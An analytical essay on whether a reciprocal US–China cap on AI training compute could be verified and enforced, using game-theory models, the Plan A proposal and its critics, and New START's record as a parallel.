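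A follower's own research is more dangerous than diffusion because it doesn't slow down as the gap closes, and it speeds up as compute grows. After two years, a follower that relies entirely on its own research has 28% of its original catch-up time left, compared with 48% for the follower in the main example.

Cheaper monitoring could make these agreements possible. At half the baseline cost, the window needs to be only 3.45 months, so even a rival with as much compute as the leader could join. But by Gan's formula, such an agreement would last only about five months, or 11 months if the rival had half the leader's compute. To make it last much longer, the two sides would have to keep cutting the cost of monitoring or stop compute from growing.

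A longer lead would also help. For an agreement to start at the baseline cost, the leader would need to be 11.6 months ahead of a rival that had equal compute and learned nothing from the leader, or 4.9 months ahead if that rival had a quarter as much compute. If the rival does learn from the leader, better security is a useful substitute for chip controls. In the main example, halving diffusion lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, while cutting the rival's own research by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5. Unlike export controls, security also works against a rival that makes its own chips.

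### A rival that has already caught up

A shared compute cap may leave the two sides level, so a secret advance by either one would immediately put it ahead. If any lead were decisive, the other side would have no time to respond, and none of the monitoring levels Gan considers would deter a breakout.

How long an agreement between equals can last depends on how large a lead must be to be decisive, which Gan measures in months of full-speed progress. If a six-month lead is decisive, no agreement can start at the baseline cost. If it takes nine months, cooperation lasts until month 5.7, and if it takes 12, until month 12.4. Even if a breakout had to reach AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, which would take 18 months of progress, cooperation would end at month 22.8.

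If an agreement between equals failed, the race that followed could be especially dangerous. In the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, states that can see each other's capabilities sacrifice a great deal of safety when they are close and none when they are far apart. In the most decisive races, the leader's chance of using the technology safely is the gap in capability divided by "enmity", which is how much a state loses if its rival wins, on a scale from 0 to 1. With an enmity of 0.9 and a gap of 0.1, that chance is 11%. Inspections that revealed two hostile rivals to be almost equally capable could therefore make a later race riskier. In the model's less decisive races, states are safer when they know each other's capabilities.

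A reciprocal cap also has to give China time to answer an American breakout. Gan assumes that China would have 12 months to respond throughout the pause. If growing compute shortened China's window too, and 12 months of full-speed American progress were decisive, cooperation would end at month 12.4 instead of month 18.9. China could then have more reason than the United States to worry about responding too late.

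### Unequal stakes and safer restraint

In the main example, each side expects half the control over the future if they race. Cooperation lasts to month 25.7 if the leader expects 45%, to month 10.8 if it expects 55%, and to month 2.9 if it expects 60%. These results seem to conflict with the calculation that a rival with few chips has the most to lose from a race, because Gan gives each country the same share of control under the agreement as in a race. A follower that expects 40% in a race also gets only 40% by cooperating, so it is more tempted by an unanswered breakout.

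If the caps guaranteed equal control instead, a weak China would be easy to deter, but the United States would gain much less from the agreement. If the United States had ten times China's compute and expected a proportional share of control in a race, it would gain about 0.5 from mutual restraint instead of 1.5, and would pay for only a third as much monitoring. Terms generous enough to keep China in the agreement could therefore leave the United States with too little benefit.

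During the pause in the main example, the follower builds up safety knowledge at half the leader's full-speed rate. An agreement could require both countries to do the same amount of safety research and have inspectors check it. Gan estimates that this would cut the risk of catastrophe under a 36-month pause by about a third. In the game, this lowers the risk under mutual restraint from 10% to 6.8% and raises its payoff from 2.5 to 2.6. A breakout becomes less tempting and monitoring more worthwhile, so cooperation lasts to month 25.5. The benefit remains as long as checking the safety research adds less than 27% to the cost of monitoring. It also depends on more safety research reliably making advanced AI safer, which is uncertain.

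### What inspectors would see besides violations

On the first day in Gan's model, monitoring costs each country 57% of what it gains by cooperating. Real inspections might be much cheaper. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* puts the initial hardware for verifying Plan A at single-digit billions of dollars, plus perhaps 0.1–1% of the cost of each new data centre.

What inspectors learn may be a bigger problem than the expense of inspections. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) treats the budget for inspections as negligible next to the cost of arming. In its model, inspections have to reveal enough for the inspecting state to catch cheating, but not so much that it would rather exploit what it learns than keep the agreement. If catching cheating requires more access than the inspected state can safely give, no deal is possible.

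One model always allows a deal if monitoring is perfect, even when one state could break out very quickly and the other could respond only slowly. The slower state would learn of a breakout at once and respond no later than it would have without an agreement, so signing doesn't weaken its military position. In Gan's model, a short response window rules out agreement because inspectors discover violations after a random delay. For a compute cap, perfect monitoring is enough only if the cap itself doesn't slow the response. If the leading states had let their research teams disperse or cancelled chip orders, they would be less able to respond than if they had never signed.

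Coe and Vaynman find the same conflict in several historical negotiations. Iraq had ended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of the agency that guarded him. Inspectors had good reason to examine that agency because it was also responsible for hiding the weapons programmes. But the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow Saddam, so he had good reason to keep inspectors out.

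In the 1980s talks on intermediate-range missiles, the United States first proposed inspections at any time and place. American officials later realised they could not accept this themselves, since Soviet inspectors would see stealth technology and other secrets. The two sides eventually agreed on narrower inspections. The United States designed a sensor for one Soviet missile factory that could detect whether a missile leaving it was of a banned type without revealing the details of permitted ones.

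In the United States private companies own most large data centres, so inspectors could count chips without entering military bases. Checking what the chips are doing is harder, because the same chips can train a forbidden model or serve customers. Aircraft factories in the 1930s could similarly make airliners or bombers, and the great powers never managed to limit air forces. Inspectors could also spy, since a data centre may hold a company's best models, its research code and work for the armed forces. Friedman makes this objection to Plan A in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, arguing that each side would still have to trust the other not to misuse inspections in this way.

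A looser cap should need less intrusive inspections. Coe and Vaynman point out that limiting a state to a hundred nuclear weapons takes less monitoring than limiting it to none, because a few hidden weapons matter less when everyone has many. A secret training run would likewise be less alarming under a cap near the current frontier than under a complete pause.

Engineers could also design checks that expose less. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider one especially promising. Inspectors would let groups of, say, 128 chips exchange data quickly among themselves but restrict their connection to everything outside the group. The chips could still answer customers' questions, but they could not efficiently take part in a large training run, and the inspectors would never need to see any code. A data centre could also declare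 what its chips had done and let inspectors rerun a sample of the work at a site both governments trusted, though Scher and Thiergart admit that agreeing on a site would be difficult. Third, a tamper-proof processor attached to each chip could compare the chip's activity with its declared task. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years.

Inspectors would have to cover small sites as well as large ones, because a state could spread a forbidden run across many clusters of around 5,000 chips each. Most of the methods still needed years of research when Scher and Thiergart surveyed them in November 2024, and Friedman reports that Plan A's own assessment lists core work on inspections and data protection as not started or behind schedule. Governments that wanted a cap before these methods were ready could instead send people into the data centres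 to count chips and install cameras. That would work sooner but reveal much more to the other side.

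## Would the injured side really resume the race?

Suppose inspectors report a breakout while there is still time to respond. The injured government must then decide whether to train the models it signed the agreement to prevent. If it believes a race could kill everyone, it has reason not to retaliate by joining one. A rival that expects this reluctance may break the cap because of it.

The more dangerous a government thinks a race would be, the more it gains from a reciprocal cap. But its threat to leave also becomes less believable, which undermines the cap.

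### When restarting pays

Gan works out when the injured side does better to restart its own programme than to keep waiting. It should restart if

(1 − p₂) × χ × Z > (c − d) + (p₂ − p₁) × Y.

The left side is the strategic position that the injured state recovers. Z is the value of sole control, χ is the share of control that the state expects in a race, and 1 − p₂ is the chance that a race ends without catastrophe. The right side is the expense and risk of recovering that position. Developing AI costs c and pausing costs d, so c − d is the added expense. Y is the value of surviving even without control, and p₂ − p₁ is the extra risk of catastrophe when two states advance instead of one.

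In Gan's baseline, the left side is 0.6 × ½ × 4, or 1.2, and the right side is 0.6 + 0.2 × 1, or 0.8. Restarting is the better choice, but only by 0.4. The table shows how that margin changes with the risk of catastrophe in a race if everything else stays the same.

| Risk of catastrophe in a race | What the cap is worth (C − R) | What restarting is worth after a violation (R − S) |
|---|---|---|
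| 20% | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 30% | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 40% (Gan's baseline) | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 0.1 |
| 60% | 2.1 | −0.2 |

The value of the cap and the value of enforcing it always add up to 1.9, because a more dangerous race lowers R but doesn't change C or S. As the danger rises, the cap becomes more valuable and enforcing it becomes less valuable by the same amount. Above a risk of about 53%, the injured side would rather wait than resume the race.

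The result also depends on how a government weighs control against survival. Gan makes sole control worth four times as much as survival without it. If survival were worth more than 3 on the same scale, restarting the race would not be worthwhile even at a 40% risk. A government that mainly wanted its citizens to stay alive would therefore be less likely to enforce the agreement by resuming the race.

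The share of control each side expects from a race also matters, and China's may be too small for the cap to be reciprocal. At the baseline risk, a state must expect more than a third of the control for restarting to be worthwhile. If control follows compute, China could expect only 10–13%, because the United States has seven to nine times as much compute. Even if the Chinese government saw no risk of catastrophe, it would need to expect 15%. On these estimates, China would have no reason to answer an American violation by racing, and Washington would know it. Beijing would need some other penalty, such as withholding rare earths, to hold the United States to the agreement.

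### A threat that becomes believable only later

Gan chose the 40% risk for illustration. Gan's simulation draws on the AI Futures Project's scenario, which is much more pessimistic. In the simulation, a race between the two countries ends in catastrophe 80% of the time, compared with 2.3% for a 36-month mutual pause.

At 80%, the left side of the condition shrinks to 0.2 × ½ × 4, or 0.4. The added expense of development alone is 0.6, so the leader would rather wait, even if restarting added no danger. More inspections wouldn't help, because the leader wouldn't act on the findings.

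The threat becomes credible later because both countries keep doing safety research during the pause, and what they learn makes a later race easier to survive. With these values, the risk in a race must fall below 70% before the threat can be credible. In Gan's simulation, the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months. At the baseline cost of monitoring, cooperation is then possible for a little over four months, until enforcement becomes too expensive at month 10.4.

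A race that is too safe causes the opposite problem. If full-speed development by the leader carried a 25% risk instead of 75%, a race between the two countries would carry a 28% risk, and the leader would be willing to resume the race from the first day. But the cap would be worth less, so neither country would pay for much monitoring. Cooperation would last only until month 0.1, or until month 5.3 if monitoring cost half as much.

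If the race is very dangerous, the agreement might not need a deterrent, because a violator also endangers itself by breaking out. If mutual restraint carries a 2.3% risk, it is worth about 2.7 to each side. An unanswered breakout is worth more than that only if the violator estimates the risk of advancing alone at below about 29%. If both governments think the risk is higher, neither wants to break out, regardless of how the other would respond.

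The cap is most at risk when the two governments disagree about how dangerous a race would be. If the Chinese government thinks its own programme is safe, while the American government thinks any race is probably fatal, China has a reason to cheat and a reason to expect no response. Openly stated American fears about AI could make this problem worse. They would help persuade China that the US wants an agreement, but also that the US won't enforce it by racing.

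### Destroying the data centres instead

Plan A relies on a harsher penalty, the destruction of both sides' new data centres. This is called mutually assured compute destruction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team at the AI Futures Project wrote the plan, explains in the interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that the United States might build its centres in Mongolia, and China might build in Canada. Each side's chips would need a regular coded message from the other side to keep running.

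If the deal collapsed, each government could stop sending the messages or send troops to seize the other's buildings. Kokotajlo expects the staff would destroy their chips rather than let a rival capture them. He wants such a step to be extremely damaging to whoever takes it, so that no government takes it over a tariff.

The plan needs such a drastic penalty because it holds back algorithms while letting chips pile up. Forethought calls these chips "dry tinder". They would make an intelligence explosion 25 times faster if the deal failed in 2033, and about 600 times faster if it failed in 2040. One commenter on Forethought's critique objects that some steps take time however many chips a developer has. If an experiment needs a week to produce a result, extra compute won't shorten it. The figure of 600 is therefore probably too high, but even a 60-fold speedup would fit a year of progress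 into about six days.

How much this matters depends on how dangerous AI would have been without a deal. Forethought points out that if an ordinary intelligence explosion were 99% likely to kill everyone, a faster one could hardly be worse. But if a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented an explosion, and the risk of extinction was only 10%, the stored-up chips could create a danger that did not exist before.

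Forethought's main doubt is whether a wronged government would carry out the destruction. In nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation keeps the United States from attacking Russia, but under Plan A the same fear would protect a violator. If the United States broke the agreement, China would hold back from destroying American data centres because the United States would then destroy China's.

The wronged state would also have to destroy the violator's chip factories, which could soon supply new data centres, and the robots that could build new factories. By the late 2030s, that would mean destroying most of the physical economy on both sides. Even then, the violator would keep its head start, and China would be back at its old disadvantage in chips. Forethought concludes that a wronged state would rather race.

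Kokotajlo accepts much of this and describes a case in which the deal has worked for several years, alignment research has made real progress, and a new president who favours AI lets American companies go ahead. Other governments aren't convinced that this is safe, but they may be "too chicken" to wreck their own economies over a danger they think probably won't materialise, and the United States calls their bluff.

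Kokotajlo still prefers this outcome to the present course, because the world would have had years to study the risks and governments that declined to destroy the chips would presumably have judged the danger tolerable. The second reason doesn't follow, since a government could put the chance of disaster at one in ten, find that intolerable, and still be unwilling to ruin its own citizens to prevent it.

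### What a head start does to matching

In Forethought's account, the injured side chooses between racing and destroying both sides' data centres. Matching the violator's compute is a controlled form of racing, so it is the penalty governments are more likely to carry out. The injured side keeps its data centres, gets better models, and can stop if the violator does.

For the same reason, matching hurts the violator less. The violator also keeps its data centres and its head start. Gan assumes that an answer within the response window fully restores an equal contest. If the violator's early start instead gives it two-thirds of the control, a race is worth 0.6 × (1 + 4 × ⅔) − 0.8, or 1.4, to the violator, up from 1.0. To deter the breakout, inspectors then need a 39% chance of catching it in time, up from 32%.

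The injured side, with the remaining third, would get 0.6 from a race, the same as it would get by waiting. If the violator's head start were any larger, the injured side would do better to wait. A successful violator can thus reduce both the punishment and the other side's willingness to impose it.

An agreement could limit this problem by capping hardware. Forethought proposes first stopping new data centres and chip factories while letting algorithms improve slowly. If such a deal failed, both sides would have to build more chips before they could race at full speed, so a resumed race would be slower and less frightening. That makes a threat to resume it more believable.

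Kokotajlo calls this a reasonable alternative but gives several reasons for preferring Plan A. One is that governments can destroy chips but can't uninvent an algorithm. Another is that developers with spare chips could use safety methods that need more computing. A method that made a model's reasoning easier for people to read, for example, might need ten times as much. The case for limiting chips seems stronger for a reciprocal cap, which has no other way to reverse a breakout.

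### Alarms that experts dispute

Before it responds, a government also has to be sure that its rival has broken the agreement. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in July 2026, compares Plan A with nuclear deterrence on this point. Radar stations in Siberia, Greenland and Canada can detect missiles in flight. The United States knows this, Russia knows that the United States knows it, and so on. The essay argues that nuclear deterrence would be much weaker if the only sign of a launch were a verdict from a panel of experts notorious for disagreeing, and that detecting a violation of an AI agreement is more like relying on the panel than on radar.

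In an example from Plan A, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning while it works. Chinese regulators think the research is fine, but American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents shout, bargain and threaten until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban that also binds the United States. The essay objects that this is not a procedure. Agreements normally limit what the parties can fight about, as the World Trade Organization's dispute rules do. Without similar rules, the agreement would amount to "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis" between two governments that can cripple each other's economies.

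Kokotajlo replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and still thought it had chosen well. He invited proposals for a better institution and argued that even open research plus the threat of destruction would improve on the present situation. The essayist answered that governments might refuse to sign because the structure was missing.

Rules written in 2026 can't cover every dangerous idea of 2031, so the two presidents will have to settle some disputes. But a reciprocal cap deters only if each side can predict what the other will treat as a violation. A ceiling in FLOP helps because experts only have to agree that a training run exceeded it, not that the run was dangerous. They can still disagree about what the chips were doing.

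Gan assumes that every finding is true. If an alarm may be false, Gan's payoffs imply that a government should restart the race only if it is at least 79% sure the alarm is right. Restarting gains it 0.4 over waiting if the alarm is right, but loses it 1.5 if the alarm is wrong, because it has started a race with a rival that was complying. If a race carries a 50% risk of catastrophe, the government should be 95% sure. Getting that sure takes time, which uses up the response window.

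Kokotajlo would make developers publish logs of their research as it happens, so that violations are detected sooner. A developer inspected once a month could break the rules unnoticed between visits, and a clever one might persuade the inspectors that forbidden training is harmless safety work. If the logs were public, rival companies and academics would check them too, though the rivals would have a motive to describe doubtful cases as violations.

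A government could also exploit the doubt. The LessWrong essay raises the concern that China might trigger the destruction of compute for reasons unrelated to AI safety if its economy depended less on AI chips than America's did, or that an unstable American president might do so. Matching invites a milder abuse, in which a state that wanted larger models anyway accepts weak evidence against its rival and presents its own violation as a response.

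### Smaller steps

A government is more likely to carry out a small threat than a large one. Kokotajlo expects governments to answer lesser dangers with tariffs, extra controls or other ordinary diplomatic pressure, and they could treat matching as another such response. Suppose one matching run adds 2 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe and brings a loss of 0.1 in Gan's units. The run is worthwhile if it recovers about 4% of sole control, whereas a full race has to recover a third.

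Small steps also give the violator a chance to stop after each one. Gan's model leaves this out, because a state in the model cannot turn back once it starts to advance. Much of the value of matching might come from violators complying to avoid a second or third step. Once the violator complies, though, the injured side gains more by forgiving it than by taking a last step to retaliate.

A rising ceiling like Plan A's makes matching easier still, because the injured side would only be taking a planned step early. It would have less time to prepare, but it would not have to build something it thought nobody should ever build.

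Small steps work best when the violation is slow. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports an estimate that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing AI chips, and that a secret programme running on the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. That leaves plenty of time for a gradual response. Small steps would be useless in the case that worries Forethought, in which a violator that has accumulated chips for years uses its large declared data centres to reach superintelligence within a week.

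### Keeping capacity ready

A state can also make its threat more believable by paying for part of the response in advance. If the leading states already had chips, staff and a training plan waiting, restarting would cost them less. Suppose they had already spent 0.2 of the 0.6 in added development costs. The right side of Gan's condition would fall from 0.8 to 0.6, and they would be willing to restart at risks of up to 60% instead of 53%.

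But a country could also use capacity held ready for answering a breakout to start one. Under Gan's formula, a reserve that doubled the compute available for American research would cut China's time to answer a secret American advance from 12 months to 9.3. A reserve that quadrupled it would leave 7.0 months, barely above the 6.89 required for an agreement at the baseline monitoring cost.

A reserve that let the United States respond to China two months sooner could thus shorten China's warning by almost three months. China would then want its own reserve, and each government would have less time to check an alarm before acting on it.

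Each side could keep its reserve chips in sealed stores that the other side watched. Breaking the seals would be visible, so a side could use the reserve to answer a violation but not to commit one in secret. This wouldn't cover the chips that serve customers, which a company could also switch to research. Kokotajlo estimates that leading companies spend perhaps half of their compute on research and training, and suggests a rule that would cut this to 20%. A company that went back from 20% to half would have 2.5 times as much research compute without buying any chips. Its customers would notice the worse service, which might warn the other side.

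### Deciding in advance

The treaty could provide that if a joint inspectorate confirmed a violation, the injured side's compute cap would rise to a stated level for a stated number of months. This would make the response predictable and show that it was not itself a new violation. But the clause would not require the injured side to race, and a government that would have preferred to wait without it could still prefer to wait.

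Forethought suggests that, as chips pile up, governments could remove the choice by letting highly reliable AI systems bomb data centres without human approval when they detect a violation. A timid president could then no longer hold back the response, but a false alarm would also trigger an attack. Neither government seems likely to accept such an arrangement.

Matching allows a gentler version. A national law could make matching the default by letting companies train up to the higher ceiling once inspectors confirmed a violation, unless the president stopped them within, say, 30 days. A rival would probably find this more believable than a promise to act, because the companies would be eager to begin.

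### Companies and voters

Domestic politics would make it hard to destroy compute. Presidents change, public support for a pause can fade, and Forethought notes that Nvidia successfully lobbied Washington over export controls on its chips. A plan to destroy most of the economy would meet far stronger resistance than export controls did.

With matching, the same companies would instead urge the government to respond, because developers would get to train larger models and chipmakers would sell more chips. They might also urge it to keep responding after the violator had stopped. Their lobbying makes the threat more credible but the agreement less stable. A rival complies because it expects compliance to keep the leading states within their own cap. If it thinks American companies will find a pretext to leave the agreement no matter what it does, it has less reason to comply.

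American voters might oppose resuming the race even after a serious breach. Kokotajlo thinks large parts of the American public already want heavy regulation of AI, regardless of what other countries do. Those people might see a foreign violation as a poor reason to let American companies take the same risk. Companies, however, could press the president to resume the race over even a trivial breach, and Beijing would have to guess whether they or the voters would prevail.

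### The temptation to make a new deal

Once a violation has happened, both governments have a reason to negotiate instead of racing. Gan does not model this, but with these payoffs it could badly weaken deterrence. Suppose again that the violator's head start would give it two-thirds of the control. A new agreement on those terms would be worth 0.9 × (1 + 4 × ⅔) − 0.2, or 3.1, to the violator and 1.9 to the injured side. The injured side would have good reason to accept, since it would get only 0.6 by racing or waiting.

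A violator that expected such a deal would have almost nothing to fear from inspectors. It would get 3.2 if they missed the breakout and 3.1 if they caught it, compared with 2.5 for complying. Even if getting caught meant returning to the original equal terms, it would still get 2.5, so it could gain by cheating and would lose nothing if caught.

To deter a breakout, the parties have to make the violator worse off before they restore the agreement. They could require a fixed period of racing, or the violator could lock away its new model and pause development while the injured side caught up. Either way, the injured government must insist on the penalty and refuse a quick settlement. If it chose to race, it would take the risk that led it to sign the agreement, even though it could accept a settlement worth three times as much as racing.

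## What did New START's mutual ceilings achieve?

New START, in force from 2011 to 2026, is the closest recent parallel to a reciprocal compute cap. The treaty set equal ceilings on the long-range nuclear weapons of the United States and Russia. Both countries make their own weapons, so neither could enforce the ceilings by cutting off the other's supplies. For the treaty's last three years, Russia refused to carry out much of it but promised to stay within the ceilings.

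### Three limits and what they left out

Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed the treaty in April 2010. The text, *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*, gave each side until February 2018 to meet three limits:

- 1,550 deployed warheads
- 700 deployed launchers, meaning land-based missiles, submarine missiles and heavy bombers
- 800 launchers in all, including empty silos, empty submarine tubes and bombers out of service

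New START's warhead limit was 74% below the 6,000 that the 1991 START treaty allowed, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* explains that the limit on all launchers was meant to prevent a breakout. Without it, a country could have kept hundreds of empty silos and filled them quickly.

Each side could choose its own mix of weapons and replace old ones with new. The parties counted the warheads actually on each missile, but counted each bomber as one warhead. This made counting easy but left a large gap between the treaty count and the number of warheads bombers could carry. *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 300 warheads are kept at US bomber bases. The United States could load them onto bombers without adding to its total under the treaty.

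The ceilings did not cover warheads in storage or short-range weapons, and Russia has many more short-range weapons than the United States. They also did not cover the weapons of Britain and France, both American allies, because the treaty limited only the two countries that signed it. The treaty barred both signatories from giving long-range weapons to anyone else, but it exempted existing arrangements, which allowed the United States to keep supplying Britain with submarine missiles.

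### How each side checked the other

Twice a year, each side declared its totals and the number of warheads at each missile and submarine base. Between declarations, it notified the other side of changes. For example, it gave notice within 48 hours when a new missile left the factory, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New START Treaty*. Both sides also promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or hide weapons from them.

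Satellite images can't show how many warheads are inside a missile, so inspectors had to check in person. When they arrived at a base, they received a list of how many warheads each missile there carried. They then picked one missile and counted its warheads. The hosts could cover each warhead, so the inspectors learned the number but not the design.

Each side could check up to ten missiles a year in this way. If a country had lied about a tenth of its missiles, ten random checks would have had a 65% chance of exposing the lie. Kristensen and colleagues report that the two sides had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged 25,017 notifications by the time Russia suspended its participation.

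Either side could leave on three months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests. Russia never used this clause. It announced a suspension instead, which the treaty did not provide for.

### Russia suspends and the United States responds

Russia stopped admitting American inspectors in 2022, the year it invaded Ukraine. In February 2023, President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the whole treaty. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Russia would resume participation only if the United States ended its support for Ukraine and arms control talks included Britain and France.

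The US State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) describes most of the steps that followed. Two news reports, Isachenkov's *Russia stops sharing missile test info with US, opens drills* (2023) and Madhani's *White House wants to engage Russia on nuclear arms control post-treaty* (2023), describe others.

| Date | Russia | United States |
|---|---|---|
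| 31 January 2023 | | Declares Russia in violation for refusing inspections |
| 21 February 2023 | Announces the suspension | |
| 28 February 2023 | Gives formal notice and stops sending notifications | |
| March 2023 | Withholds its data, rejects an emergency meeting and says it has stopped giving notice of missile tests | Withholds its own data, proposes the meeting and calls the suspension legally invalid |
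| 1 June 2023 | | Stops sending notifications |
| 2 June 2023 | | Offers talks on a future agreement without conditions |
| December 2024 | Repeats its promise to keep to the limits but won't discuss American doubts | |

The American response didn't get Russia to return to participating in the treaty. There were still no inspections, data exchanges or meetings of the treaty's commission at the end of 2024, and none had resumed when the treaty expired.

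This was close to tit-for-tat, since the United States withheld the same things that Russia had withheld. But it did Russia very little harm. The United States publishes more about its nuclear forces than any other country, and it voluntarily released its 2023 totals, according to HSToday's *U.S. Releases Nuclear Weapons Data, Urges Russia to Reciprocate*. Russia could still learn much of what would have been in the notifications, while the United States lost information that it couldn't easily replace. This fits Downs and colleagues' warning that an equal response may be too weak a punishment. Russia's main demand also concerned Ukraine, and withholding treaty information was unlikely to change that demand.

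When inspections collapsed, neither government openly raised its warhead numbers in response. Both kept the limits but dropped the means of checking them. A partial release would do the opposite, lifting the limits but keeping the inspectors.

### A possible violation of unknown size

In a January 2025 report to Congress, the State Department said Russia had probably been close to the warhead limit for much of 2024 and "may have exceeded" it "by a small number" for parts of the year. The public version doesn't give the size of the possible excess. Russia's last declaration, for September 2022, listed 1,549 warheads, one below the limit of 1,550, so even routine changes on a few missiles could have put it over. An excess of 50 warheads would have been about 3% of the limit.

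The department had high confidence that Russia had not engaged in large-scale activity above the limits. It also judged that Russia's violations did not threaten American security and that there was no dangerous imbalance between the two arsenals. Two years earlier, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, it had concluded that Russia was probably under the limit at the end of 2022 and that any earlier excess was not militarily significant.

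The United States raised its doubts with Russia several times but did not add warheads of its own. This was probably sensible, because the evidence was uncertain, the suspected violation was small, and a real American violation would have given Russia an excuse for more. But because matching never happened under New START, the treaty provides no direct test of whether it works.

### An offer to keep the limits without a treaty

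New START allowed only one extension, of up to five years, which the two sides used in 2021. On 22 September 2025, as the treaty neared its end, Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same. The offer included no inspections. It also depended on the United States not upsetting the balance in other ways, and Putin named American plans for missile interceptors in space (Liang 2025, *Russia Proposes One-Year New START Extension*).

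President Donald Trump first called Putin's offer a good idea but did not formally reply. When the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, Trump instead called for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty". Negotiators in Abu Dhabi had reportedly discussed an informal six-month understanding, but American officials did not confirm it (Liang 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, later explicitly rejected Putin's offer and called New START a "bad deal".

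American objections were mainly to what the treaty left out. Thomas DiNanno, the senior US arms control official, wanted limits on all Russian nuclear weapons, including short-range ones, and on China's growing arsenal. Schneider (2026) defends the decision on different grounds in *No Extension of the New START Treaty?*, arguing that Russia had been violating the treaty for years and was now offering a promise nobody could verify.

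Russia then adopted a reciprocal cap on its own. On 11 February its foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would respect the old limits "only as long as the United States does not exceed" them. No treaty is in force, so the only penalty for exceeding the limits is that the other side could do the same.

Both countries have since taken steps that would make an increase easier. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Nuclear Weapons Issues & The Accelerating Arms Race* (2026) reports that the United States tested a land-based missile with two warheads on 3 March. Under the treaty it had deployed these missiles with one warhead each. Congress had also provided $62 million to start reopening submarine tubes that the navy had closed to meet the limits. In May Russia successfully tested Sarmat, a heavy missile meant to replace a Soviet one, though the treaty would have allowed that test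 too.

In June, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute expected nuclear deployments by the United States and Russia to rise in the years ahead, according to Defence Industry Europe's *SIPRI says nuclear-armed states are expanding and modernising arsenals*. In December, the Arms Control Association was still urging both countries to pledge not to add warheads to existing missiles and bombers, in *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026).

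Talks have not begun, though the Kremlin said in late September that they should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but they set no date for it and announced no arms control negotiations, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Abdalla (2026) reports in *Trump invokes Yalta talks as he outlines vision* that the next day Trump cast doubt on whether the United States would cut its arsenal at all. Putin's one-year promise runs out in February 2027, and Russia has said it will then decide whether to continue.

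### Why neither side went far above the limits

Both governments could have added many warheads quickly, because they had plenty in storage and room for them on deployed missiles. The table gives the Federation of American Scientists' estimates of how many each could add.

| | United States | Russia | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombers | Up to 800 | Hundreds | Days or weeks |
| Submarine missiles | 400–500 in practice | 200–300 | Months |
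| Land-based missiles | Up to 400 | About 400 | Probably years |

*Nuclear Weapons Without Limits* (Knox, 2026) similarly estimates that the United States and Russia could each field hundreds more weapons within weeks and double their deployed forces within a few years. On missiles alone, the United States could add 800 to 900 warheads and Russia 600 to 700. Neither could expect to get far ahead for long, so a threat to match the other's increases should work. However, Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, warned that Russia might load its warheads faster.

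Some evidence suggests that this threat mattered to Russia. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda et al., 2026) attributes Russia's nuclear programme partly to a strong desire for parity with the United States. Lavrov's promise was explicitly conditional on American restraint. Russia also seems to have given something up, since the Federation of American Scientists believes that Russia removed warheads from several types of missile to get under the limit.

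But fear that Russia would match it can't explain why the United States stayed so far below the limit. In March 2023 it had 1,419 deployed warheads, 131 fewer than the treaty allowed, and Russia would have had no grounds to respond if the United States had deployed those too. The bomber rule is stronger evidence, because it allowed the United States to load hundreds of weapons onto its bombers, yet the United States has kept them in storage since 1992.

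The simplest explanation is that American planners didn't want more weapons. When the treaty began, the US State Department said its limits were based on the Pentagon's analysis of what the country needed. The nuclear strategy the Biden administration published in 2024 did not order an increase, although a congressional commission had recommended preparing for one in 2023. The treaty did require some cuts. The United States closed four launch tubes on each of its missile submarines to meet the limit of 800 launchers, and it had exactly 800 in 2023.

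Cost explains the number of launchers better than the number of warheads. Russia had only 540 deployed launchers at its last declaration, 160 below the limit, and it has struggled to replace its old missiles with new ones such as Sarmat, which was due in 2018. In the United States, the Congressional Budget Office estimates that nuclear forces will cost $946 billion from 2025 to 2034. Howard (2026) complains in *Fewer Boomers. Fewer Tubes. More Adversaries* that the navy's next missile submarines will have 192 tubes in total, compared with 336 on the present fleet as built. But loading stored warheads onto existing missiles is much cheaper than building new ones, so cost alone would not have stopped either side from exceeding 1,550 deployed warheads.

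New START thus seems to have constrained the United States fairly little and Russia somewhat more. Its record shows that equal ceilings can last for years between hostile governments, though for the most part neither wanted much more than the ceilings allowed. It is weak evidence on whether both sides would keep to a compute cap as low as MIRI's, which would require them to give up something they very much want.

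### A few extra warheads change very little

A nuclear deterrent works as long as enough weapons would survive an attack to do terrible damage in return. Fifty more Russian warheads would not stop American submarines at sea from destroying Russia. The State Department could therefore report a possible violation and say in the same document that it posed no threat.

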